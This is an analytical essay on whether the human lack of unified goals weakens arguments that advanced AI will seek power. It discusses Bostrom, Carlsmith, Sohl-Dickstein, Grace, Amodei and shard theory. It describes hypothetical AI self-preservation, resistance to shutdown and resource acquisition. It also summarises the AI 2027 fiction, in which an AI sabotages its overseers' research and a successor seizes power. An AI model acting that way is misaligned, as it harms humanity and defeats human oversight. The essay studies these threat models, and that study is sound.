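# Whether humans are unified planners, and what that means for arguments about AI power-seeking

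## The planner assumed in AI risk arguments

Many people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to come from systems that try to gain power because power would help them reach whatever goals they have. Power here can mean control over resources such as money and computers, over other agents, including people, or over one's own future options, including the ability to avoid being switched off. The agent in the usual examples is a unified planner, meaning that it has one stable ranking of outcomes and one controller, plans far ahead, and habitually searches for the best means to its ends. Critics object that humans, the most capable general planners in nature, don't fit this description because they contradict themselves, change their minds and drop their plans halfway. But plenty of humans still seek power, so it is unclear what their disunity implies about machines.

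### The argument in dispute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the prediction as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a step towards it. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, improving technology, and acquiring resources. For example, a superintelligent system that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. He added in a note that humans might count as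 threats and certainly count as resources.

This thesis leaves a gap between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do. J. Dmitri Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. David Thorstad (2026) makes the same point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob the bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe requires even more, since agents would have to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that many authors infer that agents will pursue what is useful to them by assuming that artificial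 agents have goals and optimise them in roughly the way economic theory describes. Thorstad directs his objections elsewhere, but this assumption is the one relevant to this report.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked the idea into a longer argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, and they concern the period up to 2070:

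1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans using models of the world, and whose models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would lead to.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
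4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

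Step 1 makes an assumption about agency by definition, because the systems in question are planners. Step 2 also relies on one, because it requires incentives to favour planners specifically, not just capable machines. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require strategic planning, and Carlsmith says he would take substantial comfort from learning that planners had no special usefulness. Steps 3 and 4 rely most on the assumption. They depend on Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence, which says that if a system misbehaves by planning strategically towards a faulty objective, we should by default expect it to seek power on some of the inputs it could receive. This requires an inference from "power would serve the objective here, and the system is in a position to notice" to "the system will go after power here". Carlsmith names this as one of the places where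 his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Step 5 depends more on how capable the systems are and how people respond, though a long campaign against human resistance would presumably also require some constancy of purpose. Step 6 is a value judgement.

### Five properties that can come apart

This kind of unity consists of several properties, and an agent can have some without the others. A twenty-year-old woman who wants to become a surgeon can serve as an example.

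A person with a single ranking of outcomes either prefers a surgeon's life in the city to a country practice with more time for a family or does not, regardless of how the question is worded. Her preferences also are not circular. Someone who would rather be a surgeon than a teacher, a teacher than a musician, and a musician than a surgeon has no ranking of the three.

Stability means that at thirty-five she still wants what she wanted at twenty. Her goals would be unstable if she stopped caring about medicine, but not if she changed hospitals for better training, since that changes only the means. Bostrom observes that people often seem content to let their final goals drift. Some knowingly change them, as when a person who doesn't much like children decides to have one and expects to love it.

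If a woman with a single controller resolves on Monday to study on Friday night, the same controller decides what she does on Friday night. Having a single controller is different from having a ranking of options. She may be quite sure that the exam matters more than the party and still go to the party, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

A long horizon lets an aspiring doctor accept ten years of poor pay and little sleep for the sake of the thirty years after. If she cared only about the coming month, she would never enter medical school, no matter how orderly her wishes were within that month.

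The last property is active search for the best means to a goal. A student who wants to be a surgeon and takes the path her school recommends is pursuing a goal without searching in this way. If she were searching, she would list the known routes into surgery, compare them, and look for others that nobody had mentioned, such as an army scholarship, a degree abroad, or the friendship of the head of department. Forms of power such as money, reputation and influential friends help with nearly any career, so a wide enough search will find them, but a student who follows the recommended path may never think of them.

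Carlsmith assumes a more limited planner. He models its planning on modest human examples, such as getting from New York to San Francisco, cutting down a tree safely, or designing a component for a particle collider. He explicitly does not assume that the planner has long-term objectives, keeps the same objectives across circumstances, or plans all the time. He also does not rule out a planner made up of many interacting parts, none of which plans.

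Carlsmith assumes some of this unity again in a later essay, which lists what an AI system would need in order to seek power in the dangerous way. The system's planning must drive its behaviour, and the system must be coherent enough over time to carry out its chosen plan instead of abandoning it for other priorities. It must also care about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers but not have time to do so. These conditions require consistency only for the duration of one plan, which is much less demanding than consistency over a lifetime. In the same essay, Carlsmith concedes that he had earlier left instrumental convergence too vague. Little follows from a system having some incentive to seek power until that incentive is weighed against its other motives, its chances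 of failure and its best alternative.

### The economist's agent

The complete template, with all five properties, owes a good deal to economics, and it reached the debate about AI largely through the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose papers Bostrom calls pioneering. In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Among them are drives to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification. The agent he had in mind is the one in expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. It attaches a number U(w), the utility, to each way w that the world might turn out, and a probability P(w | a) to each of these given an action a. It then takes the action for which the expected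 utility is highest:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over every possible w.

This formula already contains part of the unified planner. The single function U supplies the one ranking. There is one controller, because whatever calculates the sum also acts, and the search has no limits, because the agent picks the highest value among all available actions. The formula does not require stability or a long horizon. It describes one decision, so U could be different tomorrow, and an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes can maximise expected utility as strictly as one that cares about the next million years.

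The assumptions that an agent's goals extend into the future and stay stable have to come from other reasoning. Bostrom's case for self-preservation simply assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. But he argues for goal stability, on the grounds that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them.

Omohundro argued for even the single ranking instead of assuming it. He claimed that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. If he is right, advanced systems will end up unified even if they start out muddled. A passage in Bostrom gives some reason to doubt that this holds everywhere. A clever bookmaker can offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look favourable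 but together guarantee a loss. But Bostrom points out that an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker loses little by being inconsistent, and may save effort by not correcting it. The same reasoning plausibly covers inconsistent preferences. How strongly an agent is pushed towards unity would then depend on how much disunity harms it in its actual environment.

The assumption of a unified planner is so familiar that even sceptics of AI risk arguments make it. Gallow briefly asks why an intelligent machine should have desires at all, but sets the question aside and represents his imaginary superintelligence with a single function that assigns a number to each possible world. Results from such models, including several researchers' published theorems about power-seeking, are about agents that already have a single ranking of outcomes.

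### Two charges of anthropomorphism

None of these writers thought he was describing a person. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned against expecting human traits in nonhuman minds. Bostrom quotes his example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom adds that an AI system could be stranger than the monster, because an alien would have evolved and so might well care about food, injury or its young, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

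Critics still accuse the argument of anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to machines without good reason. They may mean either of two things.

Bostrom and Carlsmith argue that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so anything that pursues objectives has a reason to seek it. One objection misreads this as giving machines a human desire for power for its own sake. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, for instance, trace that desire to an evolutionary history that machines do not share. Carlsmith replies that nobody is reasoning from "humans seek power" to "AI systems will too". The word "drive" has added to the confusion. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, compares the tendencies it describes to human or animal drives, but only in that an agent will act on them unless something contradicts them. Bostrom disliked the term because it suggests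 an urge that willpower may or may not resist. He notes that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, though nearly everyone has good reason to do it.

Yudkowsky's side has since disowned such arguments even when they support its own conclusion. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the claim that overworked AI systems would turn on people out of resentment, because it presupposes humanlike emotions. The supplement cites Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a machine that competed without any passion for chess.

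The other objection is that the argument assumes machines have a unity that people only imagine they have themselves. Deep Blue doesn't answer this, because it was a unified planner at chess. It could play without passion because it had one way of scoring positions and one search procedure that chose its moves. If the prediction of power-seeking doesn't depend on human feelings, it depends entirely on the machine's planning being structured this way, which critics of unity doubt.

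Anthropomorphism is an odd name for this second mistake, however, because it means lending a human trait to something that is not human, and on the critics' own account humans lack this unity. If so, nobody copied the template from real people. In Bostrom's paper, people appear more as exceptions to it, with goals that drift and sometimes contradict one another. The template may instead come from how people picture themselves, as someone who wants something, works out how to get it, and does it. Everyone relies on that picture when explaining why a friend bought a plane ticket, and the economist's agent looks like a tidied version of it. Carlsmith openly bases his notion of planning on the way people ordinarily predict and explain one another's actions. He knows that some dispute whether humans work like this, and answers that they come close enough, at least some of the time, for the predictions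 to succeed.

The critic's objection is therefore better stated as an objection to an idealisation that may fit neither people nor machines. An idealisation can still predict well, and a machine might fit this one better than any person does, as chess programs do within their game. The argument also may not need the whole idealisation. Carlsmith's list of things he does not assume suggests that he, at least, thinks the argument works with only part of it.

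There are roughly three views on what human disunity means for arguments about AI risk. Some hold that the risk argument rests on a false picture of intelligence, since humans, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, do not consist of a single set of goals and a mechanism for achieving them. Others think that seeking power takes far less unity than the critics suppose, and cite the many inconsistent, distractible people who have sought power and gained it. Still others say that humans are a poor guide to machines, whether the comparison supports the risk argument or undermines it, because natural selection and social life shaped human motives, while engineers produce AI systems by other methods and for other purposes.

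## The case that human disunity undercuts the argument

People who take this view point out that humans do science, run governments and design particle colliders even though their goals conflict and they often drop their plans. They see little reason to expect a more intelligent machine to settle on one goal and go after every useful means to it, including power.

### The cup of coffee

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised this objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). She was responding to Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will adopt survival as one of them, even if nobody assigns it. Mitchell called this a very old argument and asked why anyone thinks an agent would operate that way. She said it seems obvious to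 many people because it is the "rational" thing to do, "but that's not how humans operate." Someone you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the resources in the world, or do everything possible to make sure nobody can stop them. She concluded that the argument rests on "an assumption about the way intelligence works that isn't really correct".

Mitchell also cited the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who holds that it is big corporations that really pursue a single goal, increasing shareholder value, whatever the consequences. She thinks people model their fantasies about AI on corporations. If Chiang is right, his example is a problem for her objection, because corporations are made up of the same disunited people who don't go to extremes to fetch coffee.

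Mitchell's point about the coffee example can be read as a broader claim that restraint comes with intelligence as we know it. The person who goes for the coffee also has a meeting at eleven, a sore knee, and a sense of how much trouble a colleague's drink is worth. They weigh the request against these concerns and put limited effort into it, without needing a rule against seizing the coffee supply. The risk argument instead treats restraint as something that engineers would have to build in.

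But a perfectly unified planner that wanted coffee in the next five minutes would also just walk to the kitchen. Gathering the world's resources is slow and risky, and would add almost nothing to its chance of getting the coffee. Gallow gave the same kind of reason for not trying to become a billionaire. The coffee example therefore fits both accounts of intelligence and is no evidence for one over the other. A better test would be a case where someone passes up power that would help a great deal with little downside. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is such a case, but he refuses because of what he values. An agent can care about many things and still rank outcomes consistently, so he would still refuse if he became perfectly unified.

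Mitchell also compared chatbots with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Nobody worries that Sora will try to avoid being shut off before it finishes a clip, and she thinks people suspect chatbots of this only because chatbots use language so well. This may explain why people see survival instincts that aren't there. The comparison has less force against Carlsmith's argument, which covers only systems that make and carry out plans.

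### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher now at Anthropic, argued that the usual story of AI catastrophe requires machines to become "supercoherent" as they get smarter, meaning much more coherent than any human or human institution. Yet he called people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, a "hot mess", and he saw no clear sign that smarter people are more consistent. His hot mess theory of intelligence holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He expected this because acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

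In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to find out whether informed people's judgements fit the theory. The fourteen volunteers all had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five volunteers, one of whom had also listed the organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Using separate groups prevented any rater's opinion about how the traits are related from shaping both rankings. Sohl-Dickstein also kept his hypothesis to himself and shuffled the list for each rater. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, restates the survey's design alongside its own measurements of inconsistency in AI models.

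He told the intelligence raters to judge capability and, as far as possible, to ignore how effectively the entity used it. He asked the coherence raters one question in three phrasings: how well one could explain the entity's behaviour "as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how closely the behaviour matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He told raters to consider what a finished machine-learning model does, not its training.

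Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and found that the entities one group judged more intelligent tended to be those the other group judged less coherent. This held separately among living creatures (including people), organisations and machine-learning models. At the same estimated intelligence, however, raters judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Comparisons between categories are also hard to interpret, because at least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than any individual person, reasoning that organisations are made up of people.

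He presents all this as a pilot study of the opinions of a small and similar group of people. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. A person can do well on one of the three phrasings and badly on another. For example, a retired teacher might sing in a choir, breed dogs and sit on the parish council. No single purpose explains her week, so she does badly on the first phrasing, but none of these activities interferes with the others, so she does well on the third. A man who joins a gym every January and quits every February has a simple goal and keeps undermining it. These two people pose quite different problems for a theory of power-seeking, but the survey puts them on the same scale.

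The question may also favour things that do very little. An oak seems coherent because a short description covers everything it does, but that doesn't make it good at pursuing a goal. As one critic noted, an oak in a box with a lever that releases water won't pull the lever when the tree is dry. A rat might learn to pull it. Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related worry that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but do more things that people don't understand and so mistake for incoherence.

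The way volunteers chose the organisations could produce the result by itself. Volunteers tend to name organisations they have heard of, and an organisation can become prominent because its people are clever or because it is unusually united. Organisations that are neither rarely become prominent, so they are missing from the list. Among those listed, the cleverer ones will tend to look less united, even if cleverness and unity are unrelated among organisations in general.

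### Capability multiplied by coherence

Suppose the raters were right anyway. Sohl-Dickstein concedes that an agent could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its objectives, because its effectiveness is roughly a product:

effectiveness ≈ total capability × fraction of that capability applied coherently.

An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 0.8 of it coherently has an effectiveness of 8. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 0.4 of it coherently has an effectiveness of 40, so it is five times as effective despite being half as coherent. Its coherent fraction would have to fall to 0.08 to cancel the tenfold rise in capability. Greater intelligence makes an agent less effective only if its coherence falls by a larger factor than its capability rises. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it collected rankings, which show that one entity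 is less coherent than another but not by how much. Sohl-Dickstein says researchers can and should measure effective capability by experiment.

His critics went further and argued that a less coherent agent can easily overpower a more coherent but weaker one. An amoeba is probably more coherent than a person, in the survey's sense, because nearly everything it does serves feeding and reproduction. People still kill amoebas in vast numbers whenever they pour bleach down a drain. The critics also mentioned the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence but passes laws that bind everyone in the country. On this reply, the important comparison is between an AI system's effective power and that of the people who might resist it, and a system that wasted more than half its capability could still be far ahead.

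The amoeba example supports the critics' case less than they want, because people who clean a sink kill amoebas as a side effect and aren't seeking power over them. Sohl-Dickstein already accepts that incoherent AI systems could cause this kind of harm, which he compares to industrial accidents and considers a more likely outcome of advanced AI than a takeover by a system with a fixed wrong goal. He also thinks such harm is less likely to surprise people, because an incoherent system's problems would be visible at every stage of development, while a supercoherent system might appear cooperative until its objective conflicted with human interests. Congress is a better example, because its members seek and obtain control over what other people do even though they constantly quarrel. But other humans enforce limits on Congress's power, so the example leaves open how an incoherent agent would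 behave without such limits.

### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

Another argument for the view is that the things people do to become more capable have little in common with the things they do to become more coherent. To become more capable, people try to earn money, make friends with powerful people, and take courses in useful subjects. To become more coherent, they might go on a long walk to reflect on what they have wanted over the years, try unfamiliar things to see if they like them, or take hallucinogenic mushrooms. These activities compete for time and limited mental capacity, because becoming capable mostly requires learning about the world, while becoming coherent requires people to understand and change themselves. Some people spend their whole lives looking for inner consistency and accomplish almost nothing else. If machines are at all similar, training them to be capable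 won't also make them coherent.

The argument includes an explanation of why minds end up disunified. Children and language models both absorb an enormous number of habits from other people before they can reflect on any of them. By the time a young woman can ask what she really wants, she already has a tangle of impulses that she can only partly inspect. She learned to act on them without having to make them consistent, which would be a separate and very large job.

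Some critics of the risk argument go further and say that a single fixed ranking is unnatural for any intelligent system. They describe human values as influences on decisions that are activated by particular situations and strengthened or weakened by experience. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet mammals seem to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. Selecting for one thing can thus produce creatures that want many others, and training might do the same. These critics also doubt Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will turn their goals into utility functions. Plenty of people would refuse a pill that replaced everything they care about with one function to maximise, and a machine with similarly changeable values might refuse too. Their opponents answer that a system could decline the pill and still build another system that maximises something.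 The critics think power-seeking might look very different from what Bostrom and Omohundro describe, but they don't claim it would disappear.

Hägele and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the same doubt. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each word or action it produces changes its state, and the state determines what it produces next. Among all such systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero, so the probability of picking one at random is zero. They infer that getting an AI system to act as an optimiser should take considerable effort. But developers don't pick systems at random. Training produces systems that write grammatical French, even though these are also vanishingly rare among the possible ones. And a system that came close to being an optimiser for long enough could do the same damage as an exact one.

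The most direct reply to the comparison between money and mushrooms is that effective people are mostly coherent about the task in hand. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand is single-minded for twenty minutes, however muddled the rest of their life may be. Coherence here means not choosing an action that leaves you with less of everything you want than you could have had. A person can want money, leisure and a happy marriage and still meet this standard. People can also become more coherent without years of reflection, for example by leaving their phone outside the bedroom if they lose their evenings to it. And making money or befriending the powerful makes someone more capable only if they succeed, which usually takes some consistency.

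Defenders of the original argument can accept much of this. They think a stretch of work is more likely to be coherent than the mind doing it, and longer tasks may well require more coherence. An AI model could then pursue one aim throughout a task but have no aim that lasts beyond it. This would change the danger but not remove it, because the model could still seek power that would be useful before the task ended.

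### What disunity would have to prevent

Human inconsistency is easy to document, in the laboratory and outside it, but defenders of this view also have to show that disunity removes dangerous power-seeking rather than just making it less orderly. A man plotting a coup may drink too much, fall out with his allies and keep changing his mind about what he will do in office, but he is still dangerous if he keeps working on the coup. By Carlsmith's later account, an AI system needs enough consistency to carry out one plan, so disunity undercuts the argument only if it would prevent that.

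The product formula probably understates how much damage these could do. It treats incoherence as a steady waste of capability, but a single lapse can make a long plan fail completely. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance at each step of giving up its plan for good. It will finish a 100-step plan about 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step plan less than once in 20,000 attempts. Such an agent could be excellent at short tasks but almost incapable of a long campaign for power. Hägele and colleagues similarly note that variance, the inconsistent part of a system's behaviour, typically builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that real-world actions are often irreversible.

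This calculation assumes that the agent never returns to a plan it has dropped. People often return to theirs, as when someone quits smoking on the fourth attempt. If an AI system lost interest in gaining power one day and saw its usefulness again the next, it would have lost only a day. So the case for safety through disunity depends on lapses that last, or on changes of goal that also remove the system's reasons for wanting power.

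## The case that power-seeking needs little unity

An agent's goals can change while its reasons for wanting power stay the same. As a young man, Napoleon was a Corsican nationalist who resented French rule, but at thirty-four he became Emperor of the French. Soldiers and a reputation would have been useful to him whether he was fighting for Corsica or for France. Careers like his suggest that the critics overestimate how much unity an agent needs to seek power. If people who contradict themselves and change sides can take over a country, an AI with the same faults might be dangerous too.

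### The argument from human example

The argument has five premises:

1. People are not unified planners. They want incompatible things, abandon their plans and give little weight to the distant future. This is an empirical claim that psychologists and economists can test.
2. Some people seek power over others anyway, and a few gain control of companies or countries. This is also empirical, and hardly anyone disputes it, though how common such ambition is remains a separate matter.
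3. The few who succeed are disunited too. This is empirical and much less certain, because they may be unusually single-minded.
4. If anyone gains power without being a unified planner, then being one is not a precondition for gaining power. This is a point of logic.
5. Future AI systems could be at least as unified as those people, and at least as good at turning the unity they have into power. This is an empirical prediction.

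It follows that an AI system could seek and gain great power without being a unified planner.

A single example can refute the claim that power requires strong unity, but it doesn't show how much unity helps. People have survived falls from aeroplanes without a parachute, but parachutes still make survival much more likely. Similarly, disunity might make a takeover much less likely. Ruling a country also falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity, the degree of power that Thorstad says a catastrophe requires. Some theorists have tried to prove results about imperfect agents rather than rely on examples, but the human case has persuaded more people.

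### From thermostats to maximisers

Unity is a matter of degree. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. It continues with a thermostat that adjusts the heat by a better method, then one that also controls the windows. A system near the far end takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. That system is close to a utility maximiser, like the economist's agent that Omohundro had in mind.

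No physical system can be a true utility maximiser, because the calculation is too large to carry out. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards particular goals without being a maximiser, so every person is at best a pseudo-agent. A pseudo-agent can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances and still pass up a good chance to do so. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along the spectrum towards utility maximisation, but "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming".

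She makes this remark in passing in an essay that lists gaps in the risk argument, and she offers no measurement to support it. She also doubts that a single spectrum captures all the differences. For example, an agent might judge its options quite consistently but have no tendency to make itself more coherent.

Useful systems could also be less unified than people. Grace calls these "weak pseudo-agents" and imagines a robot that follows a huge number of fixed rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. She expects that someone could build such a robot to tidy a house reliably. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and unless its rules happened to include reflecting on itself, nothing would push it to become more coherent. If most AI systems turn out like this robot, we can learn little about them from the human example, because they lack even the unity that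 people have.

Whether companies build such systems depends partly on what their customers want. Customers like goal-directed systems because they can hand over an objective and leave the planning to the system. A weak pseudo-agent does some of this planning, and a system closer to a maximiser would do more. But if maximisers are as destructive as the risk argument claims, milder versions should cause milder trouble, and customers would notice. Grace therefore expects companies to stop well short of full maximisers, though probably further along than is good for society, since some of the harm would fall on other people. She adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. That is true of many jobs, but companies also hire chief executives to work out for themselves how to advance the company.

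A disunited system might also try to unify itself, as Omohundro predicted. Grace shows that this could fail. Suppose a creature prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular. Grace guesses that most attempts would go better.

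### A tangle of drives that gathers power

Some stories of AI takeover already begin with a disunited agent. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its system Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the company runs 300,000 copies of it. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, which leaves it with a "complicated mess" of drives. Some concern its work, such as writing code that runs and not wasting computing power. Others, such as curiosity and a drive to gain power, are more implicit.

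The story explains how a drive for power could arise without any long-range plan. Agent-4's predecessor first works out that information, resources and people's goodwill would help it to be a better assistant, so it pursues them. Repeating this reasoning uses computing power, so training gradually removes the reasoning. The system still pursues the same things, but now wants them for their own sake.

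In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't care about being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence. AI 2027 compares the collective to human organisations, which do the same because influence helps with everything else they want, and because organisations that don't seek it tend to lose out to those that do.

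In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite warnings, Agent-4 has to design its own successor. As a person would, it has trouble telling which of its preferences are its real goals and which are urges it doesn't endorse. It puts off most of these questions and builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, which means gathering power and removing threats. Similarly, a school-leaver with no idea what to do in life might save money because it would help with many different plans.

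This reasoning has a gap, because an agent that doesn't know what it wants can't always tell which option gives it more power. A year at law school and a year at sea make different lives possible, and which year is worth more depends on the life you want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises this problem in general terms, but concludes that the prediction of power-seeking works better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is roughly Agent-4's position.

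In the story, an agent with competing drives starts the bid for power, but a unified planner carries it through. OpenBrain's researchers catch signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and Agent-5 later wins over the government and the military. The story contrasts Agent-4's competing drives with Agent-5's "ruthless efficiency and strategic focus". Agent-5 and a Chinese AI then agree on a later system, which completes the takeover. Because the story is fiction, it is evidence only of what some people who worry about takeover have in mind, not of how a real system would behave.

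### Amodei and his critics

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of a unified machine but still thinks the risk is real. He writes that pessimists assume a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which it pursues by looking only at results. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models are psychologically much more complex. They pick up many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they first learn from. He believes later training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model doesn't have to work out a method for itself and conclude that it should seek power.

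Amodei's own worry starts from the fact that AI models often behave in strange and unwanted ways. He expects some of these behaviours to be coherent, focused and persistent, and some to be destructive. In a sufficiently capable system, a behaviour with all four traits could threaten humanity. His argument therefore requires coherence in only one pattern of behaviour, and the rest of the system can be incoherent. He also says that coherence over long periods increases as systems become more capable, because longer tasks require it. If so, Grace's 2022 guess that machine learning was producing something like her rule-following robot may be out of date.

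He suggests that power-seeking could itself be a persona. Some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals, and a model might pick up the same taste from fiction. More generally, he compares training to upbringing. Most people learn not to harm others, but some fraction do severe harm because of their brains, mistreatment, obsessions or bad incentives. He fears that an AI could become a much more powerful version of such a person. This comparison makes the human example more useful, because it addresses how often things go wrong as well as whether they can.

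Critics said that Amodei had misdescribed the older argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of attacking a straw man and quoted a reply from Yudkowsky. According to Yudkowsky, people talk about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to explain, and one that wanted a hundred things would act in the same way. Suppose it values outcomes by this formula:

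U = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks.

Metal and energy are useful for making all three, so adding more goals doesn't remove its reason to acquire them.

Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter, but his agent is still a unified planner. It ranks every outcome by one formula and always acts on that ranking. Amodei was also questioning whether models pursue their goals so consistently, and Yudkowsky's reply leaves that question open. Some readers defended Amodei even on the number of goals, arguing that if extra paperclips and staples lose their value sooner than extra clocks do, the agent will eventually put nearly everything into clocks and look single-minded. They still thought he was wrong to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption, since the pessimists had argued for it openly.

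Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and especially useful to an agent that is unsure of its ultimate goal. He thinks that even an agent guided by virtues or rules would conclude that it is good to become more powerful. That conclusion seems hasty, because virtues and rules also forbid many ways of gaining power. He also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act optimally, as people do in narrow fields they have mastered. The human example matters only if this doesn't happen, because an AI that did so would be a unified planner.

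### Power without a plan

Shard theory describes how an agent could seek power without being a unified planner. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed it in 2022. In their theory, a person's values are "shards", the situation-triggered influences on decisions described earlier. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a man tells a joke and sees his friend smile, which activates his brain's reward centre. His brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. After many such events, he has a "friendship" shard that influences what he does in similar situations.

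On this account, an agent could come to seek power in two ways, one of which requires no desire for power. For example, a woman deciding whether to run for mayor might like applause, be angry about the state of the local school, and want to impress her father. None of these motives is a desire for power, but all favour running. If they outweigh her wish to spend evenings at home, she will seek office without ever having ranked her goals.

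The other way is for reward to strengthen power-seeking directly. If a system keeps receiving reward shortly after it acquires resources or influence, it may develop a shard for acquiring them. Turner discusses this possibility in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, which *AI 2027* cites in explaining how means become ends. In one reader's paraphrase of his reply to a question about the post, the whole system desires power for its own sake, and the shards' component parts are not little agents with desires of their own.

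Daniel Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI would look like ruthless optimisation or a mishmash of desires that depend on context. Whether such a mishmash would seek power depends largely on which contexts activate which desires. The woman might be ambitious in politics but let her brother decide everything at home. Shards can also oppose a bid for power. If she had to betray a friend to win, her friendship shard might stop her. Shard theory therefore shows how disunited agents could seek power but doesn't predict that they usually will. Critics of the risk argument can use it just as well.

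It is also unclear how well the theory fits people. *Shard Theory*, a review from the standpoint of psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning. But it objects that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations where people learned them. For example, someone might decide after reading a book that honesty matters everywhere. If such influences are strong, people, including those who seize countries, are more unified than a collection of shards.

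### Rare people in powerful societies

We hear about colonels who seized power but rarely about the many more officers who considered it and did nothing. Those who succeeded may have been much more single-minded than the rest. If so, the human record could support the critics, since it would show power going to a few unusually unified people rather than to the muddled majority. To find out, researchers would have to compare successful power-seekers with equally ambitious people who failed.

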